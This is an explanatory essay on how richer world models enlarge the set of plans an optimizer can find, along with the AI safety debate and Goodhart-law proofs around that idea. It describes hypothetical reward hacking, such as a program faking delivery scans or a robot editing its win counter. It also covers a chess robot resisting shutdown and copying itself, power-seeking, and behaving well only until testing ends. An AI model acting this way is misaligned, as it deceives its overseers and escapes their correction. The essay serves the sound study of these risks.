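# How richer world models enlarge the set of plans an optimizer can find

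## World models, planners and objectives

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by first predicting their results. A program that plans has a world model, which predicts what its actions would lead to, and an objective, which is the rule for ranking the predicted outcomes. The planner, called an optimizer in AI safety, generates plans, predicts their results with the world model and keeps the one that scores best on the objective. Chess programs and some robots work this way. It is less clear whether the language models that now carry out long tasks on computers do too.

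Engineers improve world models for ordinary reasons, such as helping a robot arm predict better so that it drops fewer cups. Some AI safety researchers argue that the same improvement lets a planner find more plans of every kind, including harmful ones, even if nobody gathered the knowledge to cause harm. Others reject this or accept it only with large qualifications, and much of the disagreement is about which part of a planner does which job.

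In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object called "world models" and distinguish a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. In the broad sense, a world model is anything that generates future states of the world, including a video generator. In the narrow sense, it predicts what would happen if the agent took particular actions. Planning needs the narrow kind. For example, suppose a model learns from recordings of an office where people enter the lift only when its light is on. It may predict those recordings almost perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when a robot enters with the light off.

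### A robot fetches a parcel

For example, a robot might have to bring a parcel from a mail room to a desk upstairs. Its designers give it an objective with only three rules. The robot gets 20 points if the parcel arrives, loses 1 point for every minute, and gives up after 15 minutes. Its world model contains a floor plan, the robot's speed and some information about what is in the rooms.

In each loop, the planner proposes some routes, uses the world model to predict how each would go, scores each prediction on the objective, and keeps the best route.

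| Proposed route | Prediction of the world model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main corridor and ramp | Parcel arrives after 8 minutes | 12 |
| Through the workshop | Parcel arrives after 5 minutes; the wheels crush tiles left on the floor to dry | 15 |
| Lift | Lift is out of order; robot waits 15 minutes and gives up | −15 |

The robot drives through the workshop. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the world model correctly predicted the broken tiles and the objective has no term for tiles. This is an unintended plan, meaning one that scores well in a way the designers did not foresee or want. If they subtract 10 points for breakage, the workshop route's score falls to 5 and the corridor route scores higher, although every prediction stays the same.

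Another route, through the loading bay, takes 3 minutes, breaks nothing and would score 17, but the planner never proposes it because the floor plan in the world model lacks the bay's door. This route is one of the possible plans, which are everything the robot could in fact do, whether or not it has any way of knowing so. The three routes in the table are the candidate plans, which the search generates and evaluates. The workshop route is the chosen plan. Adding the door to the floor plan lets the loading bay route, which was already possible, become a candidate.

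Computing time, as well as knowledge, limits the plans a planner can consider. A robot with four moves available at each of 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of moves, and a computer that checked a million a second would need nearly thirteen days to get through them. The planner therefore has to skip almost all of them, and how it chooses which to skip strongly affects which plans it finds.

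### The same loop on a real arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a working version of the loop on a table-top robot arm. The user supplies a picture of the desired end state, for example a cup at a new spot. An encoder, a neural network trained on video, turns the present camera picture and the goal picture into arrays of numbers called features. The planner then draws random sequences of arm movements from bell curves centred on zero, and a second network predicts the features that the camera picture would have after each sequence. The score is the distance between those predicted features and the features of the goal. In symbols, the planner looks for

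$$a^{*}_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where $a_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ movements, $s$ the present position of the gripper, $z$ the features of the present picture and $P$ the prediction for $T$ steps ahead. The double bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences.

The planner resets the centre and width of the bell curves to fit the sequences that come closest to the goal, then draws again. Engineers call this the cross-entropy method. After several rounds, the planner carries out only the first movement of the average sequence, then starts over from a new picture. In reaching tests, the gripper ended within 4 cm of its target.

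The formula scores only the predicted end state, so the arm's path affects the score only if it changes that state. The engineers also capped each movement at about 13 cm because larger ones were unusual in the training data. They chose the cap for accuracy rather than to ensure good behaviour, but it still removes plans before they are scored.

Prediction also takes a lot of compute. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot-control version of V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan one action, while a comparable planner that generates full images needs about 4 minutes.

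### Policies, rewards and horizons

Much of the research on planning comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to collect reward. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's standard vocabulary. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. A transition model, the simplest form of world model, gives the probability of each next situation after a given action in a given situation. A reward is a number attached to each step, such as the parcel robot's minus 1 per minute and plus 20 on delivery, and the usual objective is to maximize the total.

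Moerland and colleagues define a model as something that lets an agent return to an earlier state. A robot that drops a parcel down the stairs cannot undo the drop. With a model, it can simulate taking the stairs, see the predicted result, then return to the starting point and simulate taking the ramp.

Most reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight. The discount, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight shrinks at every step, so that the agent maximizes

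$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a reward of 1 at every step, this sum comes to 1/(1−γ). Researchers call that figure the effective horizon, since the agent's total equals that many steps of undiscounted reward. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives two cases from finance: γ = 0.99 with daily trading means a horizon of 100 trading days, and γ = 0.95 with weekly trading means 20 weeks. It is not a wall. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight. A planner can have a wall as well, if it simply stops predicting after a fixed number of steps, like the $T$ in the robot arm's formula. Both settings limit the planning horizon, or how far ahead consequences count. (*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the phrase for something else, an exponent in a bound on how many samples a learning algorithm needs.)

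Agents with the same perfect world model can make different decisions if their discount factors γ differ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent at a fork where the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is close to zero when γ is near 0 or near 1 and reaches 12.5 at γ = 0.5. Only an agent with an intermediate γ turns right, because a very short-sighted agent ignores the gain and a very far-sighted one counts the loss in full.

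The best planning horizon depends partly on the world model. *POMRL* (2022) compares planners by how much reward they lose by planning with an imperfect model, and finds that the best horizon lengthens as the model learns from more data. An engineer who improves a robot's world model therefore has a reason to let the robot plan further ahead.

### Tree search and sampling

Planners generate candidate plans in two basic ways. In tree search, the program lists the actions available now, uses the model to predict where each leads, and repeats the process from each predicted situation. It then scores the ends of the branches and passes the best scores back to the root. An exhaustive tree includes every sequence of actions up to its depth, but it grows exponentially with depth, which is the thirteen-day problem again.

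The alternative is to sample plans from a learned policy. A network trained on many earlier deliveries can propose a route immediately, with common routes likely and odd ones rare. These probabilities form the proposal distribution. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, in which the planner draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If an odd route has one chance in a thousand on each draw, it turns up in about 10% of batches of 100 and about 63% of batches of 1,000. Drawing more candidates finds rarer plans, but slowly, and a plan with probability zero never appears.

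AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, combines planning and learning. A learned policy picks out promising moves, the search tree grows mostly along those moves, and the search results are used to train the policy. Moerland and colleagues cite it as a system that does not fit the older division between the two. The essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* predicts that powerful future agents will also combine a strong intuition with a search that improves on it. As the title suggests, the search runs over the world model, so it can return a plan that works in the model but fails in the world.

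A world model can also propose plans. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models as world models that advise another agent in simulated worlds with several competing players. An agent choosing among its original plans and its own revisions scored 2.36 points higher when it could also choose the adviser's plans. Individual results were mixed. One adviser corrected a misread probability and saved two cities, while another raised taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, which hurt research.

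### Three ways a model gets richer

A "richer" or "better" world model may mean any of three things, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

A richer model may predict the same things more accurately. For example, the parcel robot's model already contains the ramp, but now it predicts the travel time to within ten seconds instead of two minutes. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating this effect in *RoboJEPA*. They trained robot world models of between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on top of one fixed encoder, and kept the planner's settings the same for each robot except for a longer horizon on harder tasks. In simulation, only the models with 2 billion parameters or more solved the tasks that involved handling objects. Smaller models often led the arm to open its gripper after a successful grasp and drop the object. Every search used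 the same objective and started with the same way of proposing movements, which suggests that better prediction helped mainly by ranking the candidates correctly. It probably also helped the planner propose better candidates in later rounds.

Prediction error and planning failures fell together in those experiments, but they don't always. Yu and colleagues note the well-known result that a model's average accuracy is often a poor guide to how well a planner performs with it. This is partly because of model exploitation, the tendency of a planner to pick plans whose results the model overestimates.

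The model may instead represent more kinds of things. For example, it may add tiles, people, and the fact that tiles break to a floor plan of walls and doors. Moerland and colleagues describe a line of research that builds models out of objects and their interactions rather than raw pixels, in the hope that what a program learns about one object carries over to unfamiliar scenes. This sense of "richer" affects the objective directly, because an objective can rank outcomes only by what the model represents. If the model has no tiles, the 10-point penalty for breakage never applies and the workshop route keeps its 15 points.

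A richer model may also cover more of the world, as when someone adds the loading bay. Coverage can extend beyond physical space. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) sorts models by whether they deal with physical, digital, social or scientific matters. A parcel robot might find that it can restart the lift through the building's software if its model covers the digital domain, or that it can ask a guard to hold a door if its model covers the social one. Broader coverage thus adds plans to the list of candidates, though whether those plans are acceptable depends on the building.

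### Where the loop tells good plans from bad

Write $C$ for the set of candidate plans, $M$ for the world model and $U$ for the objective. The textbook loop is then one line:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in C} U(M(p))$$

$M$ predicts the outcome of a plan, $U$ scores that outcome, and "arg max" picks the plan with the highest score. Only $U$ determines which outcomes count as better or worse. If its sign were reversed, the parcel robot would still propose the same three routes and predict the same arrivals and broken tiles, but it would then go and wait in front of the broken lift. V-JEPA 2 keeps prediction and objective separate in the same way. Its engineers trained the arm's world model on about 62 hours of video without using any information about what task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded. The system gets a goal only later, when it is given the goal picture.

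The formula simplifies real systems. Designers can rule out plans before scoring, as with the 13 cm cap, and a learned policy may already be more likely to produce some kinds of plan than others.

The four views in the dispute concern different parts of that line. Proponents of the first argue that a richer $M$ brings more harmful plans into $C$, and that an objective with gaps will sometimes rank one of them first. Their opponents answer that a richer $M$ also predicts the damage and removes errors that make bad plans look good, so the chosen plan gets safer. A third group objects that real agents draw the candidates in $C$ from learned habits, so a plan that the agent almost never proposes may pose little danger however well it would score. A fourth group would keep some knowledge out of $M$ or search $C$ less thoroughly, because nobody knows how to write a $U$ without gaps.

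## The case that more knowledge puts more harmful plans within reach

The argument has five steps, and none of them requires a planner that wants to do harm.

1. A world model does not label facts by purpose. A fact that engineers add for one reason is available to every plan it bears on.
2. The search uses whatever the model contains, because anything that changes a predicted outcome can change a score.
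3. Only the objective separates good plans from bad ones.
4. Any objective that people manage to write down leaves out most of what they care about.
5. So each gain in knowledge can add plans that the objective fails to exclude, and one of these may score highest.

After its designers subtract 10 points for breakage, the parcel robot from the earlier example uses the main corridor and scores 12. An engineer then adds the building's fire-safety manual to the world model so that the robot will keep clear of emergency exits. According to the manual, the fire alarm also unlocks every door and empties the corridors. The planner can now predict a route in which the robot sets off the alarm, drives through the unlocked doors and delivers the parcel in 4 minutes. This route breaks nothing and scores 16, which is 4 points more than the main corridor.

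More knowledge doesn't always make the chosen plan worse. If someone also adds the loading bay to the robot's world model, the robot goes that way, scores 17 and disturbs nobody. A larger set of candidate plans can't lower the best available score, but the score doesn't show whether people would like the plan.

### Wiener's checkers program and Omohundro's chess robot

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was checkers programs that used past games to adjust the weight they gave to factors such as the value and mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

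Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of a push-button war. It would have to train on war games, since no one could give it enough experience of real war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than he can sell. He wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it starts had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

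Much of Wiener's argument is about speed, as in his example of the factory owner who finds out six months too late. Wiener said less about what a machine must know before it can do damage. The checkers programs were harmless however well they played because they dealt only with checkers.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the goal of playing good chess and the fact that a robot plays no chess while it is off. It follows that the robot should try to stop people from switching it off. That fact is hardly dangerous knowledge in the usual sense, since a robot needs to know something very similar to keep its own battery charged.

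In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, Omohundro (2009) said that the robot would also break into other machines to copy itself. To plan that, it would have to know that other machines exist and can run its program.

In a subtler case from the talk, the robot's objective is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible. A robot that knows nothing about its own memory can raise the number only by winning games, but one that knows where the counter is can increase it directly and stop playing. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the stated objective while failing at what its designers wanted it to measure. Omohundro's remedy was to define the objective by what should happen in the world.

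*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026), a preprint, states that agents with world models are more capable of reward hacking because they can simulate the consequences of their actions. Its experiments examine how attackers can corrupt a model's predictions rather than this claim.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider public. In one example, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only method it knows is to behave roughly as the sponsor would like. Later it works out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. The AI's goal has not changed, but it can now think of more ways to achieve it.

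### Why people can't just list the bad plans

On Arbital, a reference website, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave several reasons to doubt that people can prevent harmful plans by thinking of them in advance and forbidding them.

One reason is that most of the world is what he calls a rich domain. It contains too many irregular possibilities for people to find all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let anyone rule out strategies that nobody has thought of. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because a person can check every game. Chess between two people in a room is very different from chess on paper. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists a dozen ways to win such a game, and most of them depend on knowledge of a particular kind:

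| What the world model has to cover | Ways to win that become available |
| --- | --- |
| How this opponent thinks | Pick moves likely to fool them; annoy them; cause a memory error |
| What people want | Bribe the opponent with candy, or the referees with money |
| The room and its equipment | Switch pieces while the opponent looks away; sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated |
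| The human body | Drug the opponent; shoot the opponent |
| Electronics | Turn circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and build a smarter agent there |

A program that models only the board can't find any of these, however strong it is. Much of the knowledge in the left column also has good uses. A chess tutor, for instance, has to understand how a pupil thinks. A connection between two things also doesn't always produce a plan. In the page's example, a pebble thrown on Earth exerts some gravitational pull on the moon, but an AI presumably couldn't use that pull to control anything.

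Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a related problem, in which people can't foresee the plans an agent will find. The usual cause is superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it does. But an agent less capable than people overall can also surprise them if it searches among options that people find hard to explore.

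The argument is stronger when the agent knows facts that people lack. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would make no sense to them because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. This is a reason not to rely on human reviewers to approve each plan, since they may not understand why a plan would work or what else it would do.

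Testing can also miss harmful plans that the AI finds only after it learns more. Suppose an AI's objective is to produce smiles. During development, the best method it can find is to make people happy, and it passes every test. Later it learns how to build tiny molecular smiley faces, and the same objective now ranks those first because it can produce far more of them. This is a context disaster, in which good behaviour in one setting fails to carry over to another where the AI has more options. It can happen without a bug or any pretence by the AI. A year of tests on the parcel robot before the engineer added the fire-safety manual would not have shown it touching the alarm.

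Suppose designers respond to each failure with a new penalty. They ask an AI to make people happy, discover that it plans to give them heroin, and penalize heroin. The next-best plan is likely to be something very similar that the penalty doesn't cover, such as another drug. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Businesses sometimes do much the same when an arrangement becomes illegal, switching to a nearly identical one that is just within the law. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to do it too. He said in a talk that if programmers gave a system a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another program to make the changes.

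The problem arises when the planner chooses plans by their results, the domain is rich, and the objective doesn't fully capture what people want. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job. In chess on a board, checkmate defines victory completely, so nobody needs to patch the definition. In the real world, "poisonous" covers a huge and irregular set of molecules. The parcel robot's breakage penalty worked well for the plans the robot could find at first, but it was no longer enough when the world model grew.

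### Strategic awareness

Most additions to a world model don't put harmful plans within reach. A robot that learns to predict its travel time to within ten seconds gains no obvious way to hurt anyone. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, singles out the kind of knowledge that matters most and calls it strategic awareness. A planner has it if its models can predict, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives.

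Carlsmith offers some test questions for strategic awareness, including "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off". A strategically aware planner could answer them about as well as a person and would use the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, doesn't qualify because its model covers only the board. A language model that could answer the questions but doesn't draw on the answers when it plans doesn't qualify either. Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars do.

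Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it removes the usual limits on damage. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its present power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Strategic awareness is only one of several conditions behind these estimates. He also warns that muddled concepts of planning and agency are among the most likely reasons arguments like his could mislead people.

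The reason to expect a planner with a harmless goal to seek power is instrumental convergence, the observation that very different goals often call for the same intermediate steps. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares this to buying plane tickets. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and knew a ticket would get them there, not because they have a separate drive to buy tickets. Similarly, a planner can seek computing power without a built-in urge to acquire it. To plan for this, it has to know that it is a program and that programs like it achieve more on more hardware. Training might also produce the behaviour without that understanding, if getting more hardware happened to advance the system's goals each time and training reinforced whatever had led to it.

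The page adds a caveat that the argument's supporters sometimes omit. Paying someone $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but a $400 ticket is the better choice. Similarly, a planner will choose a harmful plan only if it scores higher on the planner's own objective than every acceptable plan. The alarm route scored higher than the corridor, but it would have scored lower than the loading bay.

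*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) discusses strategic awareness together with a related term, situational awareness. A system has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could also form the unwelcome plan of behaving well until the tests are over.

### A random plan that works

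The boldest version of the argument is almost entirely about plans rather than the agents that make them. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (simulating an entire human brain on a computer). He argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

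Bensinger gives three reasons. The task is so hard that succeeding usually takes knowledge and technology that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats along the way. Finally, human bodies and the food, water and air that keep them alive are resources, and humans are potential threats because they could build a rival AI. He writes that "the danger is in the cognitive work," and he attributes none of it to hatred of people.

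This describes a space of plans, and connecting it with real AI requires a second claim. Bensinger holds that machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. He argues that humans share a lot of complicated mental machinery that keeps their plans within a small region, and that training doesn't reproduce it. He thinks this would hold even for systems trained to imitate people, since a system can model people without being like them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. Neither this claim nor the one about the space of plans rests on a measurement. The AI researcher Alex Turner has replied that real training doesn't sample plans evenly, so what most plans are like may be weak evidence of what a trained agent will do.

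An earlier online dialogue, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, applies similar reasoning to curing cancer. It paraphrases the researcher John Wentworth, who argues that it takes a lot of information to specify human values but little to specify acquiring resources. On this argument, most plans that would cure cancer acquire resources in ways people would object to.

A commenter objected that the argument has the same structure if you replace "cure cancer" with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs do that without hurting anybody. Others answered that chess is cut off from the rest of the world and that programmers can describe its whole search space. Their answer seems right to me, though incomplete, and it fits the idea of rich domains.

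The reply leaves open how much of the world a model must cover, and how hard a task must be, before the danger begins. The objector also listed founding a billion-dollar company and solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. One defender of the argument conceded that nobody knows where the threshold is.

### When nobody writes the goal and the model together

More knowledge can also lead an ordinary planner to harmful plans, even if it has no superhuman ability and does not seek power. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) concerns symbolic planning, in which a program reasons with explicit statements such as "the vase is intact". Engineers have often written such a planner's model and goal together. They included the effects that mattered to the task, so the goal specified exactly which parts of the modelled world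 should change and which should not.

A program that learns its model from data breaks this link. The model may contain a great many effects, and the person who writes the goal may never have thought about most of them. Klassen and colleagues describe six ways in which that person can end up with a goal that leaves something out:

1. They don't realize that a side effect is possible. Someone who sends a robot across a room may not think of the vase in its path, whereas building the model by hand might have forced them to.
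2. They understand the world and the model but not how the two correspond. For example, they don't know how small an object must be before the model counts it as "small".
3. They don't know all the terms in the model, so they can't express everything they want.
4. The model has no term for the side effect, so they can't tell the planner directly to avoid it.
5. The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and they trust it.
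6. They have no training in planning systems and expect the program to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

These problems don't all support the case against richer models. A better model would remove a missing term or a false prediction. A larger vocabulary probably worsens the mismatch between the model's terms and the world, and adds more terms that the user has never heard of. Overlooking the vase and expecting common sense depend mostly on who writes the goal, and learned models may lead more people with less preparation to write goals.

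Klassen and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test how often any of this happens. They also point out that a detailed model can help a planner avoid side effects. Added knowledge matters most for plans in which the harm is a means to the goal. A robot can't plan to protect Omohundro's off switch unless its model includes the switch, but it can break their vase without modeling it, by driving into it.

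### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the objective stays the same while the model grows. If the objective refers to what people want, a system that comes to understand people better may also rank plans better. The argument also assumes that harmful plans sometimes score better on the objective. The parcel robot drove over the tiles only because that saved time. Finally, it assumes that there are few constraints besides the objective, such as a limit on the robot's movements or a person who must approve each plan.

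The assumption that the planner's search will find the harmful plan is just as demanding. A robot that proposes routes by imitating earlier deliveries might never suggest the fire alarm, even if the manual is in its model and the alarm route would score highest. It would have to connect a sentence about evacuations with the problem of delivering a parcel.

The added knowledge must also be correct where the plan depends on it. If the robot is wrong that the alarm unlocks the doors, it empties the building and still fails to deliver the parcel. This is a false plan, one that works only in the world model, and a better model would have prevented it.

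## What can be proved about a larger set of plans

Part of this argument has a short proof, which assumes that the planner's predictions are correct, that its objective stays the same as its knowledge grows, and that it always picks the highest-scoring plan it knows of. The objective gives each plan $p$ a score $U(p)$, and $V(p)$ measures how good the plan's results are for the people it affects. Suppose learning enlarges the set of candidate plans from $P$ to $P'$ without removing any.

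1. The old best plan $p^{*}$ is still in $P'$, so $\max_{p \in P'} U(p) \ge U(p^{*}) = \max_{p \in P} U(p)$.
2. If the planner switches to a new plan $q$, it follows that $U(q) \ge U(p^{*})$, but nothing follows about $V$, so $V(q)$ may be higher or lower than $V(p^{*})$.

For example, suppose a delivery firm's planning program directs a courier, and its objective rewards deliveries recorded per hour.

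| What the program learns | Plan this makes available | U | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The usual round | A: drive the normal route | 40 | 40 |
| Traffic patterns | B: drive a faster route | 46 | 45 |
| How the scanner database records deliveries | C: enter parcels as delivered and leave them in the van | 60 | −20 |

As the program learns of A, then B, then C, it chooses each in turn. U rises from 40 to 46 to 60, while V goes from 40 to 45 to −20. The firm may have had a good reason to explain the database, such as letting the program correct mis-scanned parcels. If the firm had explained the database before the traffic patterns, V would have dropped from 40 to −20, and learning the traffic patterns afterward would not have changed the program's choice.

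The possible damage depends on how far U and V disagree. If they never differ by more than some amount ε on any candidate, then for the chosen plan $p^{*}$ and any other candidate $q$,

$$V(p^{*}) \ge U(p^{*}) - \varepsilon \ge U(q) - \varepsilon \ge V(q) - 2\varepsilon.$$

With only A and B, ε is 1, so the chosen plan can be at most 2 points worse than the best one available. Plan C raises ε to 80, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. Adding a thousand routes would not have weakened the guarantee if the objective had scored them as accurately as B.

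### Imperfect objectives that never mislead

A designer might settle for an incomplete objective, as long as a higher U never comes with a lower V. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls such an objective unhackable and proves that whether one exists depends on how many policies the agent can choose from.

Their theorem applies when the agent can adjust its policy slightly in every direction, which is possible if it can give each action any positive probability. An unhackable objective must then either rate all policies the same or rank them exactly as V does. Suppose three routes score 0, 1 and 10 on U and 0, 9 and 10 on V, so both rank the routes in the same order. A courier who tosses a coin each morning to choose between the worst route and the best averages 5 on both. The coin toss therefore scores higher than the middle route on U but lower on V.

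*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a similar impossibility result for inaccurate world models and corrects an earlier theorem about finite sets of policies. Under a mild condition, any finite set of policies allows an unhackable objective that ranks the policies differently from V.

The impossibility result shows only that U and V disagree about some pair of policies. The disagreement may be tiny, and the planner may never have to choose between those two policies.

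### When more options still help

The courier's three plans show what can happen but not how often. To estimate that, suppose the objective is $U = V + X$, where X is a random error. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner uses best-of-n sampling, scoring each plan by U.

Since V and X vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The standard deviation of U is √2. If $M_n$ is the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, the expected V of the chosen plan is

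$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}\cdot M_n = \frac{M_n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Plans drawn | Average U of the chosen plan | Average V of the chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

On average, half of the winning score is error, so the plan's V is well below its score. Its average V of 2.29 is still higher than the V of about 99% of plans drawn at random. If the error's standard deviation were three times that of V, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would still have an average V of about 1.03.

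*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the standard result that $M_n$ is at most $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ and approaches this bound as $n$ grows, so each tenfold increase in the number of plans brings a smaller gain than the one before. Under these assumptions, a larger set is still better for everyone at every size.

### Why heavy-tailed error removes the gain

The result depends on how often the objective is wrong by an enormous amount. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Stock market returns are a common example, whereas bell curves are light-tailed.

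Suppose the error X has a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x. An average plan, with V = 0, needs an error of 100 to score 100, which happens about once in a million draws. A plan with V = 5 needs an error of only 95, which is about 17% more likely, but only about one plan in 3.5 million is that good. Nearly all the plans that score 100 are therefore ordinary plans with a huge error. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, the most likely way to score 10 is with V = 5 and X = 5, which is about 72 billion times more likely than V = 0 and X = 10.

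In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version. They consider a planner that picks at random from the plans scoring above a threshold, much like a quantilizer, a proposed safer design. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V above the threshold returns to that of a random plan as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V instead rises without limit.

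The name refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Kwa and colleagues mainly studied language models trained on human ratings. Engineers usually penalize such a model for drifting from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the effect of errors in the ratings. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while hardly drifting at all, by very rarely producing an output whose reward is far too high. Its outputs are then on average no better than before.

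The return to average can be slow. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 512 candidates and a bounded V. With the heaviest-tailed errors, V rose at first and then fell. With only slightly heavy-tailed errors, V was still rising at 512 candidates, although it provably falls back eventually. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, V levelled off above the average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also finds that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy tails, because the winning score grows slowly with n.

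With independent errors, the planner loses the benefit of its search but does no worse on average than picking a plan at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The courier's −20 is an example of the strong form, which independent errors of this kind don't produce.

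### When the objective errs most on bad plans

Errors in a real objective are seldom independent of V. The courier's records are a good measure of ordinary routes, because a parcel has to arrive before anyone scans it. But they are a very poor measure of plans that change the records directly, and those plans tend to be bad. When errors depend on V in this way, even light-tailed errors can ruin the result.

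Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the objective scores very good and very bad plans correctly, but its scores for middling plans have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling plans, so the true value V of the selected plans returns to the average.

The outcome is worse if the errors vary most on the worst plans. Gui and colleagues prove that with normally distributed errors of this kind, the chosen plan approaches the worst possible one as n grows. In their simulations, V fell by as much as 1.94 from its peak, on a scale from about −1.73 to 1.73, and ended lower than random choice would give. In one failing case the objective still had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so a test of its average accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

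Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the turn comes when every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average, with mean $\mu_c$ against $\mu_w$, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ against $\sigma_c$. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

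$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If right answers score 2 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 3,000 samples. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 2 reduces this to about 7. The formula only approximates the best number of samples, but it shows how much the safe amount of search can depend on a modest change in the errors.

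Dependence between V and the error isn't always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that if V and the error are jointly bell-shaped, selecting for U keeps raising V as long as V varies more than the error does, whether or not the two are correlated. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low V. In that case, selecting for U drives V to its minimum, and this happens faster when the tail is lighter. So the weight of the tail is not enough to predict the outcome.

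Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers as people would, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had reported in 2023 that answers eventually get worse as a system optimizes harder for such scores. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on V.

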